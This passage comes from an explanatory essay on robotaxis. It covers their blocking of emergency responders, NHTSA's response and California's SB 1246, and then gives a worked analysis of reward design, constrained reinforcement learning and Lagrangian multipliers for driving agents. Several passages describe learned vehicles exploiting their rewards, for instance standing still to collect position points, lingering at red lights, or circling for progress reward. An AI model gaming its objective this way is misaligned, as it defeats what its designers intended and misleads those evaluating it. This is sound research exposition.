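If the more detailed version is right, the car followed a rule that usually works. A driver who meets an ambulance should make way and wait, and stopping at the kerb does both. But this car was halfway through a U-turn and could have made way only by completing the turn or backing up, so it blocked the road when it stopped.

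The delay was short and probably hurt nobody. The ambulance driver had to look for another route, and the officer moved the car within two minutes of arriving, according to KSAT's *Questions about self-driving cars amplify after one blocked an ambulance* (2026). Robert Luckritz, the head of the local ambulance service, said that the first crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds and that he did not believe the car had affected any patient. But more than 20 crews and other units responded to this shooting, and a blocked ambulance matters much more when it is the only one on its way.

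City officials discussed the case at a council committee meeting in April, which Waymo did not attend. Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026) reports that the company said it had given officials a confidential account and would improve its emergency procedures. It did not publicly explain how it would improve them. First responders at the meeting also complained that driverless cars had ignored officers directing traffic and had driven through flooded roads.

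In Dallas, as in Austin, someone had to move a robotaxi manually. Body camera video shows a deputy constable driving away an empty Waymo that blocked emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion (DeLatte, 2026, *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*).

This remedy requires controls that a person can use. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals, so a firefighter who wants to move it has to use the touchscreen. In Jalopnik's *Tesla Cybercab's Touchscreen Is Already Proving To Be A Problem*, an Austin fire captain who had attended Tesla's training worries that the screen may not work if the user's hands are gloved or sweaty, the screen is cracked or the power is out. If the screen fails, first responders have to call Tesla and show identification to a camera. Jalopnik knew of no emergency response that a Cybercab had obstructed.

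### The federal letter and the new rules

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless vehicles that it had found a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke, flashing lights and traffic cones. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, said developers could not excuse these failures by calling emergency scenes rare "edge cases". He called the failure to handle such scenes a functional insufficiency, told developers to work on it immediately and said meetings would be held by the end of the month.

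The letter doesn't count incidents, so it cannot show whether they had become more frequent per kilometre or whether there were simply more robotaxis on the road. It also covers two opposite faults, stopping where the car blocks an ambulance and failing to stop before driving past flares into an emergency scene. A developer that responded only by making its cars stop more readily might reduce the second fault and increase the first.

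The federal government has since worked mostly on future rules and guidance. At the end of July, Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, reported a new public docket for federal guidance on emergency responders and remote assistance, the first update of such guidance since 2017. NHTSA had already begun work in March on performance requirements for automated driving. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), these requirements must be objective and have objective tests. That may be difficult for a situation as variable as an officer waving cars around an accident. A national strategy published on 3 September announced further rulemaking but created no binding duties.

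California acted faster, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1246 on 30 September. Conklin (2026), in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, had argued on behalf of the state's cities that companies had no duty to send anyone to a stalled vehicle, which could leave local emergency staff to deal with it. The table lists the main duties described in Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026), including some already in force.

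| Duty of the company | In force from |
|---|---|
| Answer an emergency phone line within 30 seconds | July 2026 |
| Equip each vehicle so that officials beside it can talk to a remote operator | July 2026 |
| Direct the fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official message | July 2026 |
| Immediately send a technician who can move or tow a vehicle that obstructs traffic or emergency access | July 2028 |
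| Keep enough capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions | July 2028 |
| Tell local governments where the vehicles are, and in what condition, during a fleetwide failure | July 2028 |

The duty to send a technician shortens t, the time a stopped vehicle spends where it is dangerous or in the way. The early version of the bill required technicians to respond within 10 minutes, regardless of traffic. The law as signed requires immediate dispatch, which does not guarantee when the technician will arrive.

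Cities and counties will be able to seek penalties of up to $10,000 per vehicle, but only if the vehicle blocks first responders during an emergency for more than 30 minutes. The Austin car's stop was far shorter than that. The penalty therefore gives companies a reason to clear vehicles that have broken down, but little reason to prevent the short obstructions that matter most to an ambulance crew.

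Texas has also tightened its rules, requiring robotaxi companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026).

### Driving on when the vehicle should have stopped

In November 2026, California restricted Waymo because its robotaxis had kept going when they should have stopped or slowed. Three of them drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic. On 11 November, the DMV banned the company's driverless vehicles from all California freeways (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, Associated Press). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in every city where it offered them. It said the construction zone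 incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

Waymo had tried to fix this problem before the November incidents. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the company paused freeway rides after similar incidents in the spring and recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis in June.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled its cars because they could pass a school bus with flashing red lights, sometimes after first slowing down or stopping for it. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software update had worked. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, most of the violations occurred after Waymo said it had updated all the affected cars. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. A car that has stopped for a bus still has a reason to stay stopped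 while the lights are flashing, even if there is a gap in the traffic.

### Sorting the incidents by cause

Tandon and colleagues classify 11 incidents by the part of the driving software that fell short. Perception detects and recognises what is on the road, planning chooses a path, and control carries out the planned movement. Control appears in seven incidents, planning in six and perception in five. These totals add up to more than 11 because seven incidents fall under two headings.

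In one planning failure, during severe weather in Austin, several robotaxis pulled over as their safety rules required, but in places where they partly blocked traffic, including a ramp. Stopping may well have been right, but the researchers recommend choosing better places to stop. In a control failure in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not move. For this kind of failure, the researchers recommend that the car pull over before it stops, which is possible only if enough of its systems still work.

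The headings fit other cases less clearly. The researchers assign the Austin ambulance case to perception and planning, but if Waymo's account is correct, the car detected the ambulance and the fault was mainly in its plan to wait halfway through a turn. They assign the Cruise dragging to perception and control, though the rule to pull over after a supposed side impact was also part of planning. Designers can use the headings as a useful checklist of places to look for a fault, but incident reports rarely contain enough detail to confirm where the fault was.

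The collection is also broader than its title suggests. One incident involves a delivery robot, and in another the police stopped a car that was driving at night without headlights. In two more, vehicles drove through emergency scenes or away from police officers. These are failures to deal with people in authority, and they are not evidence that stopping was the wrong response.

Tandon and colleagues drew their cases from news reports, public hearings and official documents, and call the sample small. They do not calculate how often robotaxis stop badly per kilometre. Incidents that someone filmed, or that happened in a city with critical officials, are more likely to appear in these sources than incidents where a car blocked a quiet street at night. The survey therefore shows which kinds of failure occur, but not which is most common or whether one company performs better than another.

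The researchers propose that vehicles interact more with people by recognising gestures, following spoken instructions and receiving remote guidance. In one controlled test they cite, a system recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time. That is about three errors in a hundred, and smoke, darkness or improvised gestures would make the task harder. They also want the software to estimate its confidence that a person has the authority to give instructions, because otherwise anyone in a reflective vest could redirect a robotaxi.

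### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Developers answer this criticism by pointing out that their vehicles crash less often than human drivers. In its post on the power cut, Waymo referred to "a record of improving road safety" but gave no crash rates. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by insurers, found that Waymo's robotaxis had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers would have had, according to Streetsblog USA's opinion piece *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026).

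Police-reportable crashes include many in which nobody is hurt, so the figure does not measure how many injuries the robotaxis avoid. Any such comparison also depends on how well the researchers match the robotaxis with human drivers on similar roads at similar times. An advantage on city streets may not hold on freeways.

The official crash counts are inconclusive. NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems between June and the end of 2025. That number includes crashes that other drivers caused, and it can't be converted to a crash rate because the agency's notice doesn't give the distance driven.

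The evidence on deaths is even thinner. Waymo reported more than 100 million miles of driverless travel by December 2025. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that human drivers have one fatal accident in about 30 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had three or four fatal accidents over the distance Waymo reported, so one or two more or fewer would change the comparison considerably.

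Even a perfect crash rate would not reflect most of the harm described above. Streetsblog USA points out that crash statistics do not capture vehicles that block emergency responders or bicycle lanes. The car in Austin hit nobody, so it would not be counted. A count of a robotaxi's own collisions may also miss a crash between two human drivers swerving around the stopped vehicle. The Cruise case would count as one collision with a pedestrian, just as it would have if the vehicle had stayed where it first stopped.

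## Weighing collisions against arrival in one score

Neither a crash rate nor a count of arrivals covers both crashes and unfinished trips, so a designer who wants the software to account for both can add them together in one score. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), current reward functions for driving are typically weighted sums of this kind, with further terms for factors such as comfort and traffic rules.

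In the simplest version, arrival is worth 1, a safe stop without arrival is worth 0 and a collision costs C. The expected score of a policy is then

score = probability of arrival − C × probability of collision

C is the number of arrivals that one collision cancels out. Here are the scores of the three policies for four values of C:

| C | Parking | Careful driving | Hasty driving | Best policy |
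|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.979 | 0.985 | Hasty driving |
| 50,000 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.495 | Careful driving |
| 500,000 | 0 | 0.48 | −4.005 | Careful driving |
| 2,000,000 | 0 | −1.02 | −19.005 | Parking |

Over a million trips, hasty driving results in 15,000 more arrivals and nine more collisions than careful driving, so it scores higher as long as C is below about 1,667 (15,000 / 9). Careful driving results in 980,000 arrivals and one collision, so it scores higher than parking until C reaches 980,000. Above that, parking has the highest score.

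Setting the penalty too high therefore makes stopping in the emergency lane the best-scoring choice again. With C at two million, the expected collision penalty for each kilometre of careful driving equals a tenth of the value of an arrival. If a stop is harmless, a vehicle with more than 10 km to go scores best by pulling over and staying there, and it should drive on only if the remaining distance is shorter. If a designer keeps raising the penalty to be on the safe side, the fleet will give up its longest trips first.

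The exact value of C within the range from 1,667 to 980,000 matters once something goes wrong. If the vehicle's sensor fails 5 km into the trip, finishing the trip has a risk of 15 in a million, and waiting 10 minutes for help in the emergency lane has a risk of 2 in a million. If the stop ends the trip, driving on gains one arrival for an extra risk of 13 in a million, which is worthwhile as long as C is below about 77,000. With C at 50,000 the vehicle would drive on with the failed sensor, and with C at 100,000 it would pull over. Both values make a healthy vehicle drive carefully, so a designer has to test C on faults as well as on ordinary trips.

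Sunberg and Kochenderfer warn that the weights are often difficult to choose before solving the problem, and that a weighted sum cannot find every Pareto-optimal policy. Suppose a fourth policy, timid driving, causes half a collision per million trips and arrives on 40% of them. It is Pareto-optimal among the four policies because careful driving has more collisions and parking has fewer arrivals. But timid driving beats parking only if C is below 800,000, and it beats careful driving only if C is above 1,160,000. No value of C meets both conditions, so as the designer raises C, the best policy changes directly from careful driving to parking. The designer loses little by missing timid driving in this case, since a fleet that drove carefully on half its trips and cancelled the rest would have equally few collisions and arrive on 49% of trips.

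### How much risk a penalty accepts

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, offer a way to translate a penalty into kilometres. They compare a trip that reaches its destination, a trip that goes well until the vehicle crashes halfway, and a vehicle that stays parked. Then they look for the indifference point, the probability of success p at which driving and parking have the same expected score:

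score(parked) = p × score(arrival) + (1 − p) × score(crash)

With 0 for parking, 1 for arrival and −C for the crash, this becomes 0 = p − (1 − p) × C, so p / (1 − p) = C. At the indifference point, the vehicle completes C trips for every crash. It also covers half a trip before the crash, which gives

distance per collision = (C + 0.5) × trip length

A designer might choose a collision penalty of C = 5 because it looks severe next to an arrival reward of 1. On a 20 km trip, the break-even distance is then 5.5 × 20 = 110 km, so a vehicle that crashes once every 120 km would score higher than a parked one.

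The formula can also be used to find C from a required level of safety. If the vehicle should stay parked unless it can drive a million kilometres per collision, C has to be 1,000,000 / 20 − 0.5, or about 50,000. This sets only a minimum standard for driving. At C = 50,000, hasty driving with one collision in two million kilometres still scores higher than parking, and the vehicle drives carefully only because careful driving scores higher still.

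One value of C cannot suit every trip. With C = 50,000, the break-even distance is about 100,000 km per collision on 2 km trips and 10 million km on 200 km trips. A fleet that makes mostly short trips would face a much laxer standard per kilometre. To keep the standard constant, the designer has to set C in inverse proportion to trip length, which makes it about 500,000 for a 2 km trip.

Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that a designer can add the terms without inventing weights. For deaths, they point to the value of a statistical life that the US Department of Transportation uses to weigh small reductions in risk, which was $11.6 million in 2020. If an arrival is worth $20 to the passenger and one collision in 200 is fatal (both figures are invented), deaths cost $58,000 per collision on average, so C is 2,900. At that value, careful driving barely scores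 higher than hasty driving, and one collision per 58,000 km is acceptable. Including injuries and damage would raise C. The method makes its assumptions explicit, but it may produce a standard that no regulator would accept.

A single C also does not account for how severe a collision is. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, recommend a penalty that depends on how severe the collision is and who is involved. Real damage is hard to calculate in advance, so some designers use the vehicle's speed at impact instead.

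### The audit of published reward functions

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely, writing to the researchers for missing details. They could score the three drives under nine of the ten reward functions. Seven functions scored crashing halfway higher than staying parked. One of the seven came from a racing video game, where crashes injure no one.

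The reward function published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, is one of the seven. It gives 1 point for each metre the car moves towards its destination. In Knox and colleagues' reconstruction, a crash that wrecks the car and leaves it in the wrong lane loses the car about 2 points. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway scores 501, one that stays parked scores 0, and one that completes the trip scores 1,003.

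A vehicle trained on this function would not seek out crashes, because a complete trip scores twice as much. The wrong order matters when the vehicle cannot finish the trip safely, as in dense fog. It should then stay parked, but the function rewards it for driving as far as it can.

The other two functions put parking above the crash. One is for crossing an intersection. It gives 1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2 seconds. A successful left turn scores 0.8, waiting until the 20-second limit scores −1 and a crash halfway scores −10.1. The indifference point is about five successful turns per crash, or 0.11 km per collision. For the other function, from a planner for driving through crowds called LeTS-Drive, Knox and colleagues calculated 1.02 km per collision. (Anyone who repeats this calculation should use a crash score of about −2,342, because the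 −515.71 printed in the paper does not lead to the published result.)

For comparison, the researchers estimated how far Americans drive per police-reported crash. None of the nine functions set a stricter safety standard than the driving of a drunk 16- to 17-year-old. Under even the strictest, LeTS-Drive's, a vehicle could crash 2,000 times as often as that teenager and still be acceptable. The comparison is crude, since Knox and colleagues call the human figures very rough bounds, and the routes for the two strictest functions are only 20 and 40 metres long and consist entirely of difficult driving. But a crash for every five successful left turns would be unacceptable at any junction.

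Probably no one chose these risk levels deliberately. The researchers behind eight of the papers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the terms by trial and error until the vehicle drove acceptably. This can produce a reasonable driver in the simulator, but it doesn't show anyone how much risk the reward function allows.

### Reward designs since the audit

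The audit's ten papers date from 2017 to 2020, but Abouelazm and colleagues found much the same practice in their 2024 review. Most of the reward functions they reviewed simply added up the terms, which gave safety no priority over progress. The only method they found for validating a reward function was Knox and colleagues' set of manual checks.

Some newer designs would fail the same test. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) rewards a vehicle with the percentage of the route it completes, up to 100 points. A collision ends the drive and deducts 1 point, so a vehicle that crashes halfway scores about 49, while one that stays parked scores 0. The later a crash happens, the fewer points the vehicle loses, because less of the route remains. Compared with finishing the route, it loses 51 points if it crashes halfway but only 2 if it crashes after 99% of the route.

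Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small so that training would not punish an inexperienced vehicle for setting off. Their vehicle still had about 85% fewer collisions with other vehicles than Roach, an older learned driver, in the same simulator. It had also trained on 30 times as much data, so the reward does not explain all of the improvement. Failing Knox and colleagues' test evidently does not prevent a vehicle from learning to drive better than its predecessors, but the reward still gives it no reason to stay parked when driving is too dangerous.

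*Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) describes a reward function with −500 for a collision and +200 for reaching the goal. These two terms alone give C = 2.5, which puts the indifference point for a 20 km trip at one collision per 60 km. The function also has terms for progress, speed and lane position, so its true indifference point may differ.

*Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) adds a term that penalises risky situations before any collision occurs, based on the distances between vehicles and their speeds. The paper also gives progress a high weight, because with a low one the vehicle might learn a policy of "always remaining stationary". In simulations of intersections without traffic lights, at the lowest traffic density, the risk term reduced collisions from 35.5% of runs to 19.6% and raised successful runs from 64% to 73.1%.

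Because many of a vehicle's failures to arrive are crashes, safety and arrival can thus improve together while it still drives badly. At the highest density, collisions fell from 62.7% to 38.8% of runs, but this was partly offset by runs in which the vehicle left the road, which rose from 0 to 12.8%. Both final rates are far too high for a public road.

### Training with a realistic penalty

A collision penalty that suits a fully trained vehicle can stop one still in training from learning. Suppose a vehicle in training crashes on 1 trip in 100 and arrives on 90. With C = 50,000, its average score per trip is 0.9 − 500 = −499.1, so it scores higher by staying parked. But a parked vehicle gathers no driving experience, so it never learns to drive well enough to improve that score.

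Knox and colleagues discuss this as an argument for low penalties and propose two ways around it. Training can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or the designer can raise the penalty gradually. In the example, driving at first scores higher than parking only while C is below 90, so the designer might start at 50. Once the learner crashes on one trip in 10,000, C can rise to several thousand, but it can reach 50,000 only when the learner completes more than 50,000 trips per crash. If the designer raises C faster than the learner improves, the learner parks. Knox and colleagues suggested this but did not test it.

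A vehicle can also learn to stand still without a high collision penalty. Jaeger and colleagues trained one with Roach's reward, which includes points for being in the right position and facing the right way. When they increased the number of driving samples used for each update from 256 to 1,024, the vehicle learned not to drive at all on many routes. A stationary car in the middle of its lane has a perfect position and direction, and the points it lost for speed were not enough to make it move. Its driving score, which combines route completion and infractions, fell from 34 to 2. When Jaeger and colleagues used their own reward, based on route completion, the same increase in samples raised the score from 21 to 38.

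*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) analyses a different problem, which is that rare collisions can make scores vary widely. It considers drives that score between −1 and 1 without an accident and −r with one. If the probability of an accident is p, accidents lower the expected score by p × r. When this amount is small, a reckless policy can score higher by completing more manoeuvres, so r has to be far larger than 1/p. The variance, which measures how widely the scores of single drives scatter, is then about p × r². For careful driving with C = 50,000, the variance is 2,500 and its square root, the standard deviation, is 50, while the average score is 0.93.

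Suppose a learner tries careful and hasty driving for 100,000 trips each. Careful driving will most likely have no collisions, which gives it an estimated score of 0.98. Hasty driving has one collision on average, but there is a 37% chance that it has none and gets an estimated score of 0.995. Overall, hasty driving gets the higher estimate in about two comparisons out of five, although its true score is little more than half that of careful driving.

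More trips reduce the noise, but if p is the probability of an accident on one trip, a learner needs 1/p trips on average to experience a single accident. For careful driving, that is a million trips, or 20 million km. A simulator can stage dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road, if the designer knows how much more often and corrects the score for it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that fixed constraints outside the learned part of the software must guarantee safety.

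Their condition that r must be far larger than 1/p can also make parking score higher than careful driving. For careful driving, 1/p is a million, and parking already scores higher when C exceeds 980,000. A penalty this strict rules out an accident rate by making every policy with that rate score worse than giving up, so the vehicle stays parked unless training has found a safer way to drive.

### Discounting a distant arrival

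The weighted score above values an arrival tomorrow as much as one today, so a vehicle parked in a safe place might wait until the roads are empty at three in the morning. Discounting makes earlier arrival worth more, and Jaeger and colleagues use it for this purpose. It also makes learning easier, because the learner can concentrate on the near future.

Discounting future rewards too strongly makes arrival almost worthless. The 20 km trip takes 720 seconds, so with a discount factor of 0.99 per second, arrival is worth only 0.0007 at the start. Collisions lose less of their weight because they can happen at any point on the trip. With C = 50,000 and the risk spread evenly over the trip, their expected discounted penalty is 0.007, ten times the value of arrival. Without discounting, careful driving scores 0.93 and parking scores 0. Discounting makes parking the better choice, even though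 the collision penalty is unchanged.

How much a discount factor shrinks future rewards depends on the length of a time step. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely used 0.99 per step (one of these values is the author's best guess), but the time steps, where known, ranged from 0.033 to 2 seconds. At 0.99 per 0.1 seconds, a reward one minute away keeps only 0.2% of its value. Knox and colleagues scored their example drives without discounting because they regard it as an aid to learning, not as part of the task.

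A discount factor of 0.9999 per second would preserve 93% of the arrival's value on the 20 km trip. The learning algorithm then has to determine which of thousands of earlier decisions led to the arrival. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the noise in training grows with the number of steps.

### Rewards for progress and penalties for slowness

Many designers try to avoid these difficulties by rewarding progress along the way. The vehicle then gets a signal every second instead of only on arrival. But if the reward depends on speed or distance travelled, the vehicle can collect it by driving in circles or, as Abouelazm and colleagues note in their review, by driving away from the destination. Designers can prevent this by measuring progress along the planned route and subtracting points for going backwards.

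Knox and colleagues compare a vehicle that always stops exactly halfway with one that completes half its trips and does not start the others. Both have the same average progress, but the researchers would much rather use a taxi service that cancels half the time than one that always drops them off halfway.

A progress reward can even make the vehicle stop in the emergency lane again. Suppose a 20 km trip consists of 19 easy kilometres and a final one with a collision risk of 2 in a million, and that C is 50,000. The expected collision penalty for the last kilometre is then 0.1. If arrival earns 1 point, the vehicle drives on. If each kilometre earns 0.05 points and arrival earns nothing extra, the vehicle scores highest by stopping 1 km short of the destination, with 0.95 points.

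Rewards for driving at the right speed can encourage needless waiting. With Roach's reward, Jaeger and colleagues saw vehicles sometimes wait at green lights. At a red light the right speed is zero, so a stationary vehicle earned points for as long as the light stayed red. Red lights in the simulator lasted much longer than green ones, so the vehicle earned more by staying for the next red phase. *CaRL* limits the total reward for a route to 100 points, so waiting earns nothing.

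A penalty for slowness can be more dangerous. One function in the audit, for driving through a roundabout, deducts 0.1 points every 0.1 seconds and 10 points for a collision, so waiting ten seconds loses as many points as crashing. If an obstacle blocks the road for longer than that, the vehicle may score higher by driving into it, because the crash ends the drive and stops the penalties. In their 2025 design, Abouelazm and colleagues chose not to penalise a vehicle that runs out of time, so that it could wait for others at an intersection. They still deduct points for driving below the desired speed, so a long wait lowers the score.

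If a safe stop ends the drive and loses no points, a time penalty can also make giving up more attractive. At 0.002 points per second, a vehicle loses 1.44 points on a 720-second trip, more than it earns by arriving, so it scores highest by pulling over at once. *Dreaming Across Towns* instead ends the drive after 10 seconds at low speed. This keeps the vehicle from idling through training but leaves it little opportunity to learn when a longer wait is right.

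### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping means adding hints about good behaviour to the real reward. Knox and colleagues found it in 13 of the 19 papers they reviewed. The hints included penalties for changing lanes, which could discourage a vehicle from moving away from a pedestrian. Among the papers they examined closely, none that used shaping explicitly separated the hints from the real objective, so a reader cannot tell which of the two the vehicle is following.

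There is a safer method, which goes back to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state a number Φ, its potential, such as the fraction of the route completed. At each step, the vehicle receives the real reward plus

γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

where γ is the discount factor. Over a whole drive, the potentials of all the states in between cancel out. What remains is the discounted potential of the final state minus the potential of the first. If the designer sets the potential to zero whenever a drive ends, the total is −Φ(first state), whatever the vehicle did on the way. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

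Without discounting, a vehicle that drives 5 of the 20 km gains 0.25 in extra reward. If it ends the drive there, the potential falls to zero and it loses the 0.25. A vehicle that drives in a circle gains nothing, because it returns to the same potential. A vehicle that reaches the destination also loses its extra reward, but it receives the real reward of 1. The learner gets a signal at every kilometre and no longer gains by stopping halfway.

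If a vehicle stands in the emergency lane forever and the drive never formally ends, it keeps the 0.25, so the designer needs a time limit at which the potential drops to zero. With discounting, the formula cancels this gain. At γ = 0.99 per second, the stationary vehicle loses 0.0025 points every second, and the discounted losses add up to exactly 0.25. If the designer discounts the rewards but leaves γ out of the formula, driving in circles can raise the score again, because the loss comes after the gain and is discounted more.

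The risk term in Abouelazm and colleagues' 2025 design does not have this form. It penalises the vehicle at every step it spends close to others, so it can change which policy is best. A designer may want that, but the term is then part of the objective, and its weight needs the same scrutiny as C.

Potential-based shaping cannot repair a badly chosen score, because it does not change which policy scores highest. With C at two million, or with C at 50,000 and a discount factor of 0.99 per second, the highest-scoring policy for the 20 km trip is to stay parked, with or without shaping.

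## Limiting the risk, or ranking the objectives

To use a weighted score, a designer has to decide how many arrivals offset one collision. Most people would find it easier to set a limit on the risk of a trip, or simply to say that safety comes first. With a risk limit, the vehicle must stay within that limit on the way to its destination. Ranking safety first gives a lexicographic order, in which arrival matters only when choosing between equally safe options.

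### Maximising arrival under a risk limit

Researchers usually model a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. The model contains the possible states and actions, the reward for each step, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on anything that happened earlier. A constrained Markov decision process, whose theory Eitan Altman set out in a 1995 report, adds a cost to each step and a limit on the costs. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, define the problem as finding the policy with the

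highest expected return, subject to expected cost ≤ d

For the 20 km trip, arrival can have a reward of 1, and a collision can have a cost of 1 and end the drive. Without discounting, the expected return is then the probability of arrival, and the expected cost is the probability of collision. The number d is the risk limit. Applied to the three-policy table, different limits give these results:

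| Risk limit d, collisions per million trips | Best policy | Probability of arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Parking on every trip | 0 |
| 0.5 | Careful driving on half the trips, parking on the rest | 0.49 |
| 1 | Careful driving on every trip | 0.98 |
| 5 | Hasty driving on 4 trips in 9, careful driving on the rest | 0.987 |
| 10 or more | Hasty driving on every trip | 0.995 |

With a limit of 5 collisions per million trips, hasty driving on every trip is too dangerous, and careful driving uses only a fifth of the permitted risk. The vehicle can stay within the limit and arrive more often than it would by always driving carefully if it chooses between the two at random before each trip. If x is the share of hasty trips, the average risk is 1 + 9x collisions per million trips. This equals 5 when x is 4/9, and the vehicle then arrives on 0.98 + 4/9 × 0.015, or 98.7%, of its trips. The best policy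 under a limit often requires this kind of random choice.

A risk limit of zero allows only parking, so it has the same result as an objective that counts only safety. A limit of 0.5 in a million is below the risk of the vehicle's safest driving, so the vehicle has to refuse half its trips. It refuses them before they start, so the limit doesn't leave any passengers in the emergency lane.

### How the multiplier finds the price of a collision

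The Lagrangian method is the most widely used way to train a policy under such a limit, according to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). It replaces the limit with a penalty:

score = probability of arrival − λ × (probability of collision − d)

The multiplier λ has the same meaning as C in the weighted score, but the designer doesn't have to choose it. Training alternates between improving the policy for the current multiplier and adjusting the multiplier to the measured risk:

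new λ = old λ + step size × (measured risk − d)

The multiplier rises while the vehicle breaks the limit and falls while the vehicle stays below it, but never below zero.

For limits between 1 and 10 in a million, the right multiplier is about 1,667. This gives careful and hasty driving equal scores, so the vehicle can mix them in whatever proportion the limit allows. For limits between 0 and 1 in a million, the multiplier is 980,000, which gives parking and careful driving equal scores. These are the break-even collision weights in the weighted score. Each multiplier is also the number of arrivals gained per additional collision allowed. Raising the limit from 5 to 6 in a million adds about 1,667 arrivals and one collision per million trips, while raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds 490,000 arrivals and half a collision.

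If the designer sets the limit at exactly 1 in a million, the vehicle drives carefully on every trip, and any multiplier from 1,667 to 980,000 supports this choice. The main attraction of the method is that training finds a multiplier in that range, so the designer doesn't have to.

In practice the multiplier may never settle. Suppose the limit is 5 collisions in a million and the multiplier starts at 0. Each round of training raises it by 100 for every collision in a million above the limit, or lowers it by 100 for every one below. Hasty driving has the highest score at first and exceeds the limit by 5, so the multiplier rises by 500 a round. After four rounds it reaches 2,000 and the vehicle switches to careful driving. Careful driving is 4 below the limit, so the multiplier falls to 1,600 and the vehicle becomes hasty again. From then on the multiplier moves between 1,300 and 2,100 in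 a nine-round cycle, with four hasty rounds and five careful ones.

The average risk over a cycle is exactly 5 in a million, but no single round has that risk. If the designer ends training after a hasty round and puts that policy on the road, the vehicle has twice the permitted risk. To keep to the limit, the designer would have to save both policies and mix them. With a step size of 10, the multiplier stays within 50 of its correct value, but the first 34 rounds all break the limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, includes the question of why training can violate a constraint even if the multiplier converges. One answer is that early rounds can break the limit before the multiplier converges, which is why they should be run in a simulator.

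The example also assumes that training measures the risk perfectly. If each round has too few trips, hasty driving often causes no collisions, and the multiplier falls even though the policy exceeds the risk limit.

With a limit of zero, the multiplier keeps rising as long as the vehicle drives, because driving always carries some risk. Once the multiplier passes 980,000, the vehicle parks. The risk is then zero, which meets the limit exactly, so the multiplier never comes down again. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes simulated agents with a limit of zero collisions and a cap on the multiplier. For the 20 km trip, a cap of 50,000 would keep the vehicle driving carefully. But the multiplier would rise to the cap and stay there, so the designer would again have set the penalty for a collision by hand.

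### Risk concentrated on a few trips

A limit on average risk does not restrict how the vehicle distributes that risk across trips. Suppose a fleet drives carefully on 999 trips in 1,000, with a risk of 1 in a million each. On the remaining trip it drives through dense fog with a risk of 1 in 250, or 4,000 in a million. The average is 4.999 in a million, so the fleet stays within a limit of 5 in a million, but a passenger in the fog faces 800 times that limit. The 4-in-9 mixture has a milder form of this problem. Every hasty trip has twice the permitted risk, and the limit would allow all of them to be in the same part of town.

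If the limit applied to each trip separately, the fleet would have to cancel the foggy trips. Over a million trips it would lose at most 1,000 arrivals and avoid four of its five collisions.

Part of the difficulty is that a single multiplier gives risk the same weight in every situation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network* calls such methods "fundamentally ill-equipped" for limits that must hold in every state. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes one remedy, a multiplier that depends on the state, so that risk can carry less weight on an empty road than beside a school. If no policy can keep the limit from a given state, the multiplier for that state grows without bound. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) trains a motion planner for driving in this way and treats the multiplier as infinite once it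 passes a set value.

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez list other kinds of limit. A designer can restrict the probability that the total cost exceeds some amount, or require that the cost stay below a limit at every step. For an electric car, they suggest limiting the energy it uses before it reaches a charging station. An average would be the wrong measure here, since spare power on one trip doesn't help a car that runs out on another.

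A limit on expected harm accounts for the severity of a collision, but it can allow a catastrophe if the probability is low enough. Some designers therefore use the conditional value at risk, which is the average harm in the worst outcomes, such as the worst 0.1%.

### A driving agent with a cost limit

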